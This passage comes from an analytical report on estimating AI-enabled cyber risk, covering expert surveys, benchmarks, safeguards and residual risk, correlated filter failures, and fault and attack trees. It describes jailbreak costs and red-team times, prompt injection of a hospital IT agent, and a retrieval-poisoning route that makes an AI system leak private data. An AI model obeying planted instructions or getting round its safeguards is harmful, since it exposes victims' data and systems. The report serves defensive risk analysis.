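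*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that can be set against the espionage result. In an investigation published in November 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A capable group seems unlikely to give so much of the work to a tool that made it less effective, though the case does not prove that the group stole more than it would have without AI.

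Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They describe the results as illustrations, not forecasts, and consider them more useful for comparing risks and seeing whether each is rising or falling. This advice is sensible, but the two doubtful decreases are a reason to be careful with comparisons too, since even their direction may be wrong.

The October 2025 level is also well out of date. OpenAI sorts its models into levels of cyber ability, and in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) it treated a new model as "High" for the first time, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, "Critical". In the version of OpenAI's framework that Jackson and colleagues summarise, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems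 without human help. The models that Murray and colleagues treated as current could solve one BountyBench task in eight. Their results for a model that solves every task are probably a better guide to the present, but the human experts disagreed most on those estimates.

### Worms, phishing and a survey of 24 risks

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (GovAI, 2026) starts from an assumed AI capability rather than from benchmark scores. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The researchers identified a bottleneck they called elite exploits, which work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without any user clicking on anything. They asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits.

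The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A ratio can mislead without its starting value. Tripling the chance from 1% to 3% adds at least $200 million to the expected damage, while tripling it from 10% to 30% adds at least $2 billion. GovAI calls the survey a pilot and stresses how uncertain the estimates are.

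The evidence for the bottleneck is better than the evidence for the damage figures. In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging worms in history. GovAI treats this as a natural experiment in which many people suddenly gained one missing ability. It was a single leak, but it suggests that other attackers already had everything else they needed.

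The survey covers worms that people write with AI's help. The Star's article *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (June 2026) describes a different kind, which uses an AI model as it spreads and can tailor its attacks to each machine. Such a worm has to find a powerful computer to run on, and attackers can't package the leading commercial models into it. Six months earlier, Murray and colleagues mentioned AI worms as an example of a new threat their choice of scenarios would tend to miss.

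Biosecurity researchers have asked conditional questions too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again assuming that language models had passed certain tests. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially under that assumption. Such questions are useful because the tests can be run later, so readers can learn whether the condition has been met even if the epidemic never happens.

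Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used phishing to show how a Bayesian network could combine different kinds of evidence. They broke the effect of AI on phishing into measurable parts, including how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can tailor them to each victim, how much of the work AI can automate and how many messages attackers send. They also considered how defenders use AI against phishing, whereas Murray and colleagues held defences constant. The network can include benchmark results, red-team exercises and reports of real attacks, and analysts can update it when any of these change. Jackson and colleagues offer it as a way to develop risk thresholds, but don't propose a definitive threshold.

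Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a much larger group. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three Delphi rounds, seeing one another's reasons and revising their answers. The study structured the group's work but did not divide the risks into stages. Experts gave a probability for each level of harm from a risk such as "dangerous capabilities" over the next five years, without having to estimate the number of attackers or what they would need to do.

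The top level, catastrophic harm, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale by late 2030. They put the chance for dangerous capabilities at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). With practical measures to reduce the risks, it fell to 12%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and the chance for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was also 12%.

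The confidence interval is narrow for such a difficult question because it covers only the uncertainty in the group's average. With enough experts, the interval would be very narrow even if they were all wrong. Saeri and colleagues similarly describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

The definition of catastrophe is also a problem because it equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. An expert thinking about stock markets could therefore give a much higher probability than one thinking about epidemics, even if they agree on how likely each kind of harm is. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and different ways for it to happen. In a staged estimate, the experts would have had to write these down.

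Readers also can't combine the results into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risk categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the 18 risks were independent, but it might be little more than 20% if all the experts were picturing the same few events. The study is better suited to its stated purpose of finding out which risks experts consider most serious.

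Agreement between these studies would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the field is small. Malcolm Murray, who led the SaferAI work, and four of the six people who wrote the Berkeley paper also co-wrote the Delphi study. Many of the Delphi study's co-authors also served on its panel.

### From a benchmark score to real harm

A benchmark score is informative about harm only if helpful and unhelpful models tend to get different scores. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model would greatly help ransomware groups. A helpful model would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and an unhelpful one 30% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is helpful:

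(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%

If it fails, the probability drops to about 6%. Now suppose models have improved so much that all the helpful ones and 95% of the unhelpful ones pass. A pass then raises the probability only from 30% to 31%. An assessor learns little from a benchmark that nearly every new model can complete, which is why Murray and colleagues looked for tests that models had not yet mastered. Because AI is improving quickly, such a test may not stay useful for long.

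The benchmark tasks must also require the same skills as the attack. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people), so they used hacking scores for that too. Yet their largest increase at the October 2025 level was in a scenario that begins with deceptive emails. A hacking score may roughly indicate how advanced a model is in general, and advanced models probably write better emails. But a developer could train a model to be much better at hacking without changing its emails, and the estimated harm from phishing would still rise.

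Even Cybench's hacking puzzles differ from real attacks, because each was designed to have a solution and no security staff are trying to throw the player out. The language model sometimes gave lower estimates than the human experts, partly on the grounds that success at such puzzles might not be much use to criminals. BountyBench is closer to real work because it uses flaws found in real software. The human experts' estimates also rose more steeply from its easiest task to its hardest than they did for Cybench, although Murray and colleagues note that the tasks they picked from BountyBench may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

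The method also assumes that if a model can solve one task, it can solve all the easier ones. But a real model might solve the hardest task and miss several in the middle, and the analyst then has to decide which level it belongs to. The ranking is also imperfect, since the fastest team can take a long time on a task that is tedious but not difficult.

Finally, the skill must be something that attackers lack. The 2017 leak suggests that makers of worms had lacked the skill to develop elite exploits. In biology, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that models that help novices answer questions may help them much less with laboratory work. If ransomware groups can already get into more networks than they have time to exploit, a model that is very good at breaking in might add very little harm.

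Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect benchmark scores with uplift. They would prefer controlled trials that compare attackers with and without AI, but nobody can run a realistic trial of espionage by a state agency, and trials can only use models that already exist. Estimates for future models therefore have to rely on judgement.

Researchers could still test parts of that judgement. In the ransomware example, AI raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 60% to 70%. Professional testers could attempt that stage on copies of a firm's network, half with a model whose benchmark score is known and half without a model. Testing one stage with one model would take about 350 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

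## Counting the developer's safeguards

In the ransomware example, AI raises expected harm from $30 million to $113.4 million a year if every group can use the model without restriction. A developer trying to prevent this needs to know how many groups would still get the model's help and how much time they would lose getting it.

### Where safeguards act

A criminal who wants help from a commercial model has to open an account, send requests and receive answers. The developer can intervene at each step. The developer also has to stop anyone from stealing the model and running it elsewhere.

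| Safeguard | Where it acts | In the ransomware example |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Before the first request | The company checks customers' identities and offers its strongest cyber tools only to security firms it has vetted |
| Refusals | Inside the model | The model declines to write code that locks a victim's files |
| Input and output filters | Between the user and the model | A separate program blocks the request or the answer |
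| Monitoring and bans | Across a user's requests over time | The company notices repeated suspicious requests, closes the account and may tell the police |
| Security of the weights | Around the company's own computers | Nobody can copy the model and run it without the other safeguards |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly separates tests of dangerous capabilities, which show whether a model needs safeguards, from red-teaming, which shows whether the safeguards it has are enough. Developers usually combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, a strategy known as defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* recommends this strategy but acknowledges that rapid development makes it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

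### What safeguards stop in tests

The presence of a filter doesn't show how much it stops. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results of running the same attacks on four leading models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those models at more than $14,200.

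That last figure is a lower limit for searches that combine already public techniques, as FAR.AI's did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

AISI often measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave these figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, and called time a "pretty rough metric". The time also varies by subject. A summary of the talk gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a company can't use a good result in biology to argue that its model is safe from misuse by ransomware groups.

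Ordinary users' experience is another kind of evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to both research and misuse. Much of that information also has legitimate uses, and a developer may have chosen to allow it, so the figure does not measure the share of attackers who would get through.

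Even a successful jailbreak may help an attacker very little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scheme that rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four qualities, including how easy it is to find. The most important quality is capability gain. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, a zero for capability gain means the attacker could have done as well with existing models or tools.

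### Residual risk in the ransomware example

Suppose the company concludes that 20% of ransomware groups would still obtain AI help. The residual risk is then:

0.8 × $30 million + 0.2 × $113.4 million = $46.7 million a year

The safeguards remove 80% of the increase in harm due to AI, or $66.7 million. AI would have raised the number of groups from 100 to 150 without the safeguards, which stop 40 of the 50 new groups from starting. Of the original groups, 80 carry on without AI and cause $24 million in harm. The other 20 and the 10 remaining new groups use AI and cause $22.7 million.

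Groups that can't use the model can still commit crimes without it, so multiplying the whole $113.4 million by 20% would be a mistake. The result would be $22.7 million, which is less than the harm without AI.

The estimate of $46.7 million assumes that each group gets either full help without delay or no help at all. It also assumes that groups stopped by the safeguards don't find similar help in another model, and that groups that get through don't sell their access and are typical of all the groups.

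The last assumption is doubtful, because richer and more skilled groups are probably more likely to get past the safeguards. If the 20% that get through are responsible for half of the harm, both with AI and without it, the total is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 113.4 = $71.7 million. The safeguards would then stop 80% of the groups but prevent only half of the increase in harm. The assumption could also overstate the harm, since a group that is good at getting around a model's safeguards may be bad at breaking into networks.

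### A safety case based on attackers' time

The company still needs a basis for the 20% figure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between AISI and outside researchers, proposes estimating how much time safeguards add to an attack and how many attackers would put up with the delay. In its example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.

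Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the model would need. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed after a given time. Each answer scores from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds the time a real user would need to get a new account, which a separate team has estimated. It leaves the tester's account open because closing it would use up the tester's time.

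An uplift model turns the lost time into expected harm. It has seven inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts a year
- *D*, the average damage per successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), how long people are willing to keep trying
- *p*_none(*t*), the chance of success after time *t* without the assistant
- *p*_pre(*t*), the same chance with an unrestricted assistant
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests a person makes per day with an unrestricted assistant
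- *E*(*r*), the time that safeguards add to getting *r* requests answered

The last comes from the testers, and specialists estimate the others, partly from tests of the model's capabilities. The calculation is:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

uplift = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk without the assistant

The chance of success with the safeguarded assistant comes from the rule *p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*), which means that an attacker makes the same progress as with an unrestricted assistant, but *E*(*r*) later.

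In this invented example, 100 novices make an attempt each year, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of causing $10 million in damage. Finishing takes 180 days without AI. An unrestricted assistant cuts this to 30 days, with the novice making two requests a day. The safeguards add one day for each of those 60 requests, which brings the total to 90 days.

| | Days needed | People who keep going that long | Expected successes | Expected damage |
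|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 5 | 0.5 | $5 million |
| Unrestricted assistant | 30 | 40 | 4 | $40 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 15 | 1.5 | $15 million |

The uplift is $35 million a year without safeguards and $10 million with them. Of the 40 people who would have finished with unrestricted help, the safeguards deter 25 and delay the other 15 by 60 days. But if 35 of the 40 were willing to keep going for 90 days, the same safeguards would prevent only $5 million of damage. The result depends heavily on how patient attackers are, which the testers can't measure.

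Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. They assume that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, that attempts are independent, and that the assistant affects the risk only by saving time. They also assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they make a fixed number of requests each day. Finally, they assume a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly.

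Raising the fixed number of attempts to be conservative can still underestimate the uplift. Suppose the release of the safeguarded assistant raises the number of attempts from 100 to 150. If the newcomers are as patient as everyone else, expected successes rise from 0.5 without the assistant to 2.25 with it, and the uplift is $17.5 million. Setting *a* to 150 gives only $15 million, because it also raises the estimate of harm without the assistant.

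The assumption about requests can also make safeguards look too effective. If safeguards added four days per request, finishing with the assistant would take 270 days. A sensible attacker would stop using it and finish in 180 days. In the model, the attacker keeps using it, so the calculated uplift can be negative.

### Testers and real attackers

Testers must be at least as good at getting past the safeguards as the attackers are, or the estimate of lost time will be too high. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of this work, pay them a bonus for success and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company, since shareholders would gain from a release. The testers can start with the easiest requests and use any resources a novice could, including money and other AI models. Experts then adjust the results for illegal methods that the testers can't try.

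These rules are sensible for novices. But an OC3 ransomware group may have ten experienced professionals and $1 million, so the company in the running example would need much stronger testers to justify its 20%.

The number of people trying matters as well as their skill. If each of ten testers has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will. If 1,000 outsiders each have a tenth of a tester's chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, and that person could share the jailbreak with everyone else. Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem and want testing to continue after release.

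### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose refusals alone would let 40% of ransomware groups through, and a filter alone would let 50% through. Multiplying these figures gives 20% for the two together, but, as with the two pumps maintained by the same crew, this is right only if the two safeguards fail independently.

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between failures, the chance that both safeguards fail is:

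*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With a correlation of 0.43, about 31% of groups would get through instead of 20%, and the residual risk would rise from $46.7 million to $55.5 million.

A correlation of this size is realistic for some safeguards. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested programs that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A judge paired with a set of fixed rules did much better. The judge missed 10.5% and the rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

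This suggests that a different kind of safeguard may add more protection than a second one of the same kind. But nobody in Yang's experiment adapted their attacks to the safeguards. The rules also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from fields they weren't designed for.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around small, older models against attackers who adapted. The safeguards' failures were not independent, though the researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from shared weaknesses and how much from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others. In every comparison precise enough to judge, combining separate measurements of each safeguard underestimated how many attacks would get past the whole set.

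Clymer and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their testers face all the safeguards at once, except for actual bans. A developer that has the resources for such a test should prefer it to multiplying separate failure rates.

### After release

A safeguard may get weaker after the test if someone finds a new jailbreak, or stronger if the developer fixes an old one. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that AISI's testers had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Because the institute tells companies what it finds so that they can fix it, even an accurate measurement can soon be out of date.

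The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore keeps updating its risk estimate. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps testers working after release, and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. If new results indicate that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To see whether a one-month limit was short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example values, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices needed time to use the jailbreak. They describe the limit as arbitrary and accept that it would be too long if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days.

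Ransomware groups might be that fast. If they all started using the model as soon as its safeguards failed, expected harm would rise from $46.7 million a year to $113.4 million. A month's delay would add about $5.6 million in expected harm.

### With and without safeguards

Murray and colleagues built cyber risk models that assume attackers have unrestricted access. They considered multiplying their estimates by the probability that an attacker gets such access, but left this factor out because even leading AI models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their risk models therefore estimate how much harm attackers could do with a given capability. Clymer and colleagues ask how much harm a particular release would add with its safeguards in place.

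A developer needs the first answer to decide how strong its safeguards should be, and the second to decide whether to release the model. In the running example, the answers are based on $113.4 million and $46.7 million, and neither figure is a correction of the other. But Murray and colleagues' reason for omitting safeguards is weaker now that some models withstand attacks that defeat others for less than $300. Assessors can no longer assume full access for every model, at least when the attackers are amateurs.

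In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost was $429 for the first model and $168 for the second, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were defending the network. The results are strong evidence that the models have dangerous skills, but they don't show how many criminals could get a released version to use them.

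### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the risk is nearly the same with the developer's safeguards as without them. Identity checks, filters, monitoring and bans don't apply to downloaded copies. Downloaded models are still trained to refuse harmful requests, but *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, reported that people with access to the weights could undo this training very cheaply, after which models answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

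Removing dangerous knowledge from the model could in principle protect it for longer, because there would be nothing left to unlock. Developers can leave such knowledge out of the training data or try to erase it afterwards. But Clymer and colleagues note that current erasure methods are fragile, and that leaving the knowledge out may not work well because much of it also has legitimate uses.

In the running example, publishing the weights could raise the share of groups with AI help from 20% to nearly 100%, and expected harm to nearly $113.4 million.

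Theft could have the same effect if the thieves shared the weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the weights reach every ransomware group at the start of the year. Expected harm for that year is 0.95 × $46.7 million + 0.05 × $113.4 million = $50 million, which is $3.3 million more than without the risk of theft. This one-year figure understates the harm from a leak because the groups would keep the weights for good, whereas a developer may be able to repair a faulty filter within weeks.

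## Alternative routes to misuse, and the routes nobody listed

A ransomware group that can't get past one company's safeguards may use another company's model, buy a ready-made tool or hire someone with the skills it lacks. An estimate for one route therefore means little until the assessor has looked at the others. Analysts often draw the routes as a tree, and three kinds are common.

### One attack drawn three ways

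The hospital agent from the earlier example handles computer faults. Attackers could send it a support request that contains hidden instructions, or they could steal a technician's password and do the damage themselves.

A fault tree, the main tool of the reactor safety study, works backward from the harm through "and" and "or" junctions:

- Ransomware locks the hospitals' files (or)
  - Attackers act through the agent (and)
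    - A request with hidden instructions reaches the agent
    - The agent follows the instructions
    - Nobody stops it in time
  - Attackers act through a technician's account (and)
    - They steal a technician's password
    - Nobody stops them in time

A failure to notice appears as a cause on both branches. If one security team watches both the agent and the technicians, poor monitoring by that team opens both routes at once. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate a shared stage once instead of once per route.

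The group that reviewed the reactor safety study thought engineers should use fault and event trees more widely. In response, the NRC published a handbook on fault trees, based on a course it had taught to more than 200 staff and contractors.

An event tree starts from a trigger and works forward. In this invented example, the trigger is the arrival of a request with hidden instructions:

| Does the agent follow them? | Do staff stop it in time? | Do the backups survive? | Outcome | Probability |
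|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | | | No harm | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | | A short interruption | 5% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Staff restore the locked files | 4% |
| Yes | No | No | The hospitals lose the files | 1% |

The event tree separates outcomes that the fault tree treats as one. Restoring files from a backup might take a few days, but losing them could close a hospital. But this event tree omits stolen passwords, because they don't follow from the trigger.

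An attack tree starts from what the attackers want. It looks much like a fault tree, but the entries are actions that someone chooses, so an analyst can attach a cost to each:

- Make the hospitals pay a ransom (any one of these)
  - Use the agent: $3,000
    - Learn how staff word their support requests: $1,000
    - Write and test hidden instructions: $2,000
  - Use a technician's account: $8,000
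    - Get a password: $3,000
    - Find and lock the files by hand: $5,000
  - Bribe a technician: $50,000

The analyst adds up the costs of steps that attackers must all complete, and takes the lowest cost where they can choose between steps. The cheapest attack costs $3,000. If the company made the agent immune to hidden instructions, the cheapest remaining attack would cost $8,000, which a professional group could easily afford.

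### One safe route among several

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is:

P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ)

Suppose attackers have a 1% chance a year of locking the hospitals' files through the agent, and chances of 20%, 15% and 10% by three other routes. The chance that at least one works is 39.4%. Removing the agent would reduce it to 38.8%.

The company could truthfully report a 1% risk while the hospitals faced a 39% risk. The 1% might also rise if the hospitals closed the other three routes, because more attackers would then have a reason to try the agent.

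### When blocked attackers go elsewhere

The estimate of $46.7 million a year for the ransomware example assumed that the safeguards stop 80% of groups from getting AI help, and that those groups then go without it. Now suppose that half of them get the same help from another model. Together with the 20% who get past the safeguards, 60% of groups have AI help, and expected harm is:

0.4 × $30 million + 0.6 × $113.4 million = $80.0 million a year

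The safeguards now prevent $33.4 million of harm instead of $66.7 million, although they work exactly as well as before.

Other substitutes are worse than an equally good model. A blocked group that returns to its older tools adds nothing to the estimate, which already accounts for those tools. A group that hires a specialist might get part of the help the model would have given. If half of the blocked groups find a substitute that provides half of the increase in harm, the total is $63.4 million. An assessor therefore has to find out whether substitutes exist, how good they are, what they cost and how long they take to find.

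Open models, whose weights are published, are the most obvious substitute. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis which found that closed models were only slightly ahead of open ones. If closed models are still only slightly ahead in the skills that ransomware groups lack, safeguards on them mainly delay misuse. In the running example, each month before an equivalent open model appears would be worth about $5.6 million. But the gap in general ability is only a rough guide to the gap in specific skills, because an open model could be close behind in conversation and far behind in finding software flaws.

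### How much risk exists, and how much one developer adds

The $80.0 million is the harm that firms can expect from ransomware groups, whichever model the groups use. To work out how much of that harm would disappear if this company withdrew its model, the assessor also needs an estimate of the harm the groups would still cause without it.

Suppose half of all groups would get equally good help elsewhere if the company had never released its model:

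| What is available | Groups with AI help | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 0% | $30.0 million |
| Other companies' models only | 50% | $71.7 million |
| Those models and this one, with safeguards | 60% | $80.0 million |
| Those models and this one, without safeguards | 100% | $113.4 million |

The company adds $8.3 million of harm a year if it releases the model with safeguards, and $41.7 million without them. So its safeguards remove 80% of the harm the company would add, but only 40% of the harm AI as a whole would add.

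The term "marginal risk" can hide this difference. Murray and colleagues use it for the increase from a world without AI to one with it, which in the table is from $30 million to a higher figure. A developer might use it for the increase from $71.7 million to $80.0 million.

For a single release decision, the harm that the developer's model adds is the more relevant figure if other developers will release theirs regardless. But that figure is a poor basis for a rule that all developers follow. If two companies release equally capable models without safeguards, and every group can use either, each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing. Yet together they add $83.4 million in harm a year. The Shapley value, which averages each company's added harm over the possible release orders, would assign $41.7 million a year to each.

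### Missing branches

These calculations cover only the routes that someone has thought of. People could allow for the rest by putting a large enough figure under "other", but experiments suggest that the figure they choose is too small.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, and a last branch for all other problems. Some people estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch of the full tree. Others did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed some branches.

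College students who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches were missing, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but the students put it at 14%. They mostly spread the missing failures over the branches still shown. Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they moved only about half as much to "other" as they should have.

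In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested three possible reasons. People may fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't list. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and so put a fault in the starting system under "battery". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that the first reason, which psychologists call availability, was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that uncertainty about categories could add to it.

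Dividing 100 failures among causes differs somewhat from estimating yearly harm. The car's failures had to add up to 100, so forgetting one cause made the others look more important. An estimate of yearly harm has no fixed total, so forgetting a route makes the estimate too low.

The ransomware example leaves out stolen passwords. It counts only deceptive emails and software flaws, which together give groups a 50% chance of getting into a network. Analysts who use Bayesian networks can add a "leak" term for routes they haven't modelled. If the unlisted routes would work at 10% of firms, independently of the other two, the chance of getting in becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%, and expected harm without AI rises from $30 million to $33 million.

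Murray and colleagues set this term to zero to keep their first models simple, and they do not claim to have included every route. Zero is almost certainly too low, though any other value would also have been a guess.

Expert review may not catch missing routes. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and shows only that he could spot wrong numbers he was shown. A comparable test of completeness would delete a route from the scenario and check whether the reviewer notices. The garage mechanics' experience suggests that many reviewers would miss the omission.

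### Extra branches

A longer list also has a problem, because how an analyst divides up a possibility can change how likely it seems. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail within the branches of the car tree made little difference, but people gave a branch more weight when it was presented as two.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. If H is the description in question, A is the alternative and s is the strength of the evidence that each brings to mind, the judged probability of H is:

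P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

"Unpacking" a description means replacing it with a list of the things it covers, and this usually increases its support, s. Suppose "a ransomware group gets into the network" has a support of 2 and "no group gets in" has a support of 8, so the judged probability of a break-in is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the assessor instead writes "a group gets in by email, through a software flaw, with a stolen password or in some other way", the support might rise to 3, and the probability to 27%. Unpacking the alternative usually lowers the probability. A list of all the defences that might hold could raise the support for "no group gets in" from 8 to 12, and the original 20% would fall to 14%.

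As a result, separate estimates for the parts tend to add up to more than an estimate for the whole. Tversky and Koehler found that this effect was weaker when people judged frequencies. An assessor could therefore ask how many of 100 similar firms a group would get into by each route, instead of the probability that it would get into one firm. This should reduce the effect but probably won't remove it.

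The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. So an assessor can't correct an estimate by assuming that detail always inflates it by a fixed amount.

It is also unclear from the total alone when the higher figure is the mistake. A longer description that mentions a "stolen password" may remind an expert of a real danger she had overlooked and so improve her estimate, or it may make an unlikely route so vivid that she overestimates the risk.

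This gives assessors some room to get the answer they want. A developer could put every kind of misuse under one heading, while a critic could split it into fifteen. Assessors comparing two models can partly correct for this by using the same list for both, because the wording is then likely to push both estimates in the same direction.

### CARMA's search for missing routes

Wisakanto and colleagues work with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). Their method, called aspect-oriented hazard analysis, is an attempt to stop assessors from looking only at the dangers that everyone already discusses. It gives them four categories to search:

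| Category | What it covers | An example question about the hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Could it plan an attack with many steps? |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows about dangerous subjects | Does it know how to disable backup software? |
| Affordances | The inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act | Which servers can it reach, and who can send it text? |
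| Impact domains | The people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer | Which patients would miss treatment? |

Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally single hazards. The lowest levels contain only examples, so assessors have to add hazards relevant to their own system. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest looking for these in catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK and databases of AI incidents, and asking experts or language models for more.

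A route to harm starts in one of the first three categories and ends in the fourth, so assessors can use event trees to work forward from an ability and fault trees to work back from a harm. One route from Wisakanto and colleagues starts with a system that can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The system later retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, then forwards private data to the attacker. A tester who only typed harmful requests into the system would not find this route.

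In bottleneck analysis, the assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system, and keeps everything else the same. For the hospital agent, she might leave its skills unchanged but imagine it with every permission a hurried technician could grant. If it could then reach the machines that control drug doses, she has found a danger that doesn't depend on a smarter model. Rodriguez and colleagues use "bottleneck" differently, to mean a stage of an attack that takes a lot of resources.

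Changing one aspect at a time misses dangers that need two changes at once, so CARMA adds interaction analysis. Assessors go through pairs of aspects and ask whether the combination opens a new route, makes an existing one worse or changes its nature. For example, an agent that obeys instructions in documents and can delete backups gives an outsider a way to delete them, although either property alone may be harmless.

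Twenty aspects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a systematic search only for pairs. For larger combinations, they rely on known threats and on ones that assessors think up.

### Broad coverage or detailed scenarios

Murray and colleagues object that CARMA's method produces a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". One of their own scenarios can take an expert a month of part-time work, so 100 scenarios could take an expert more than eight years.

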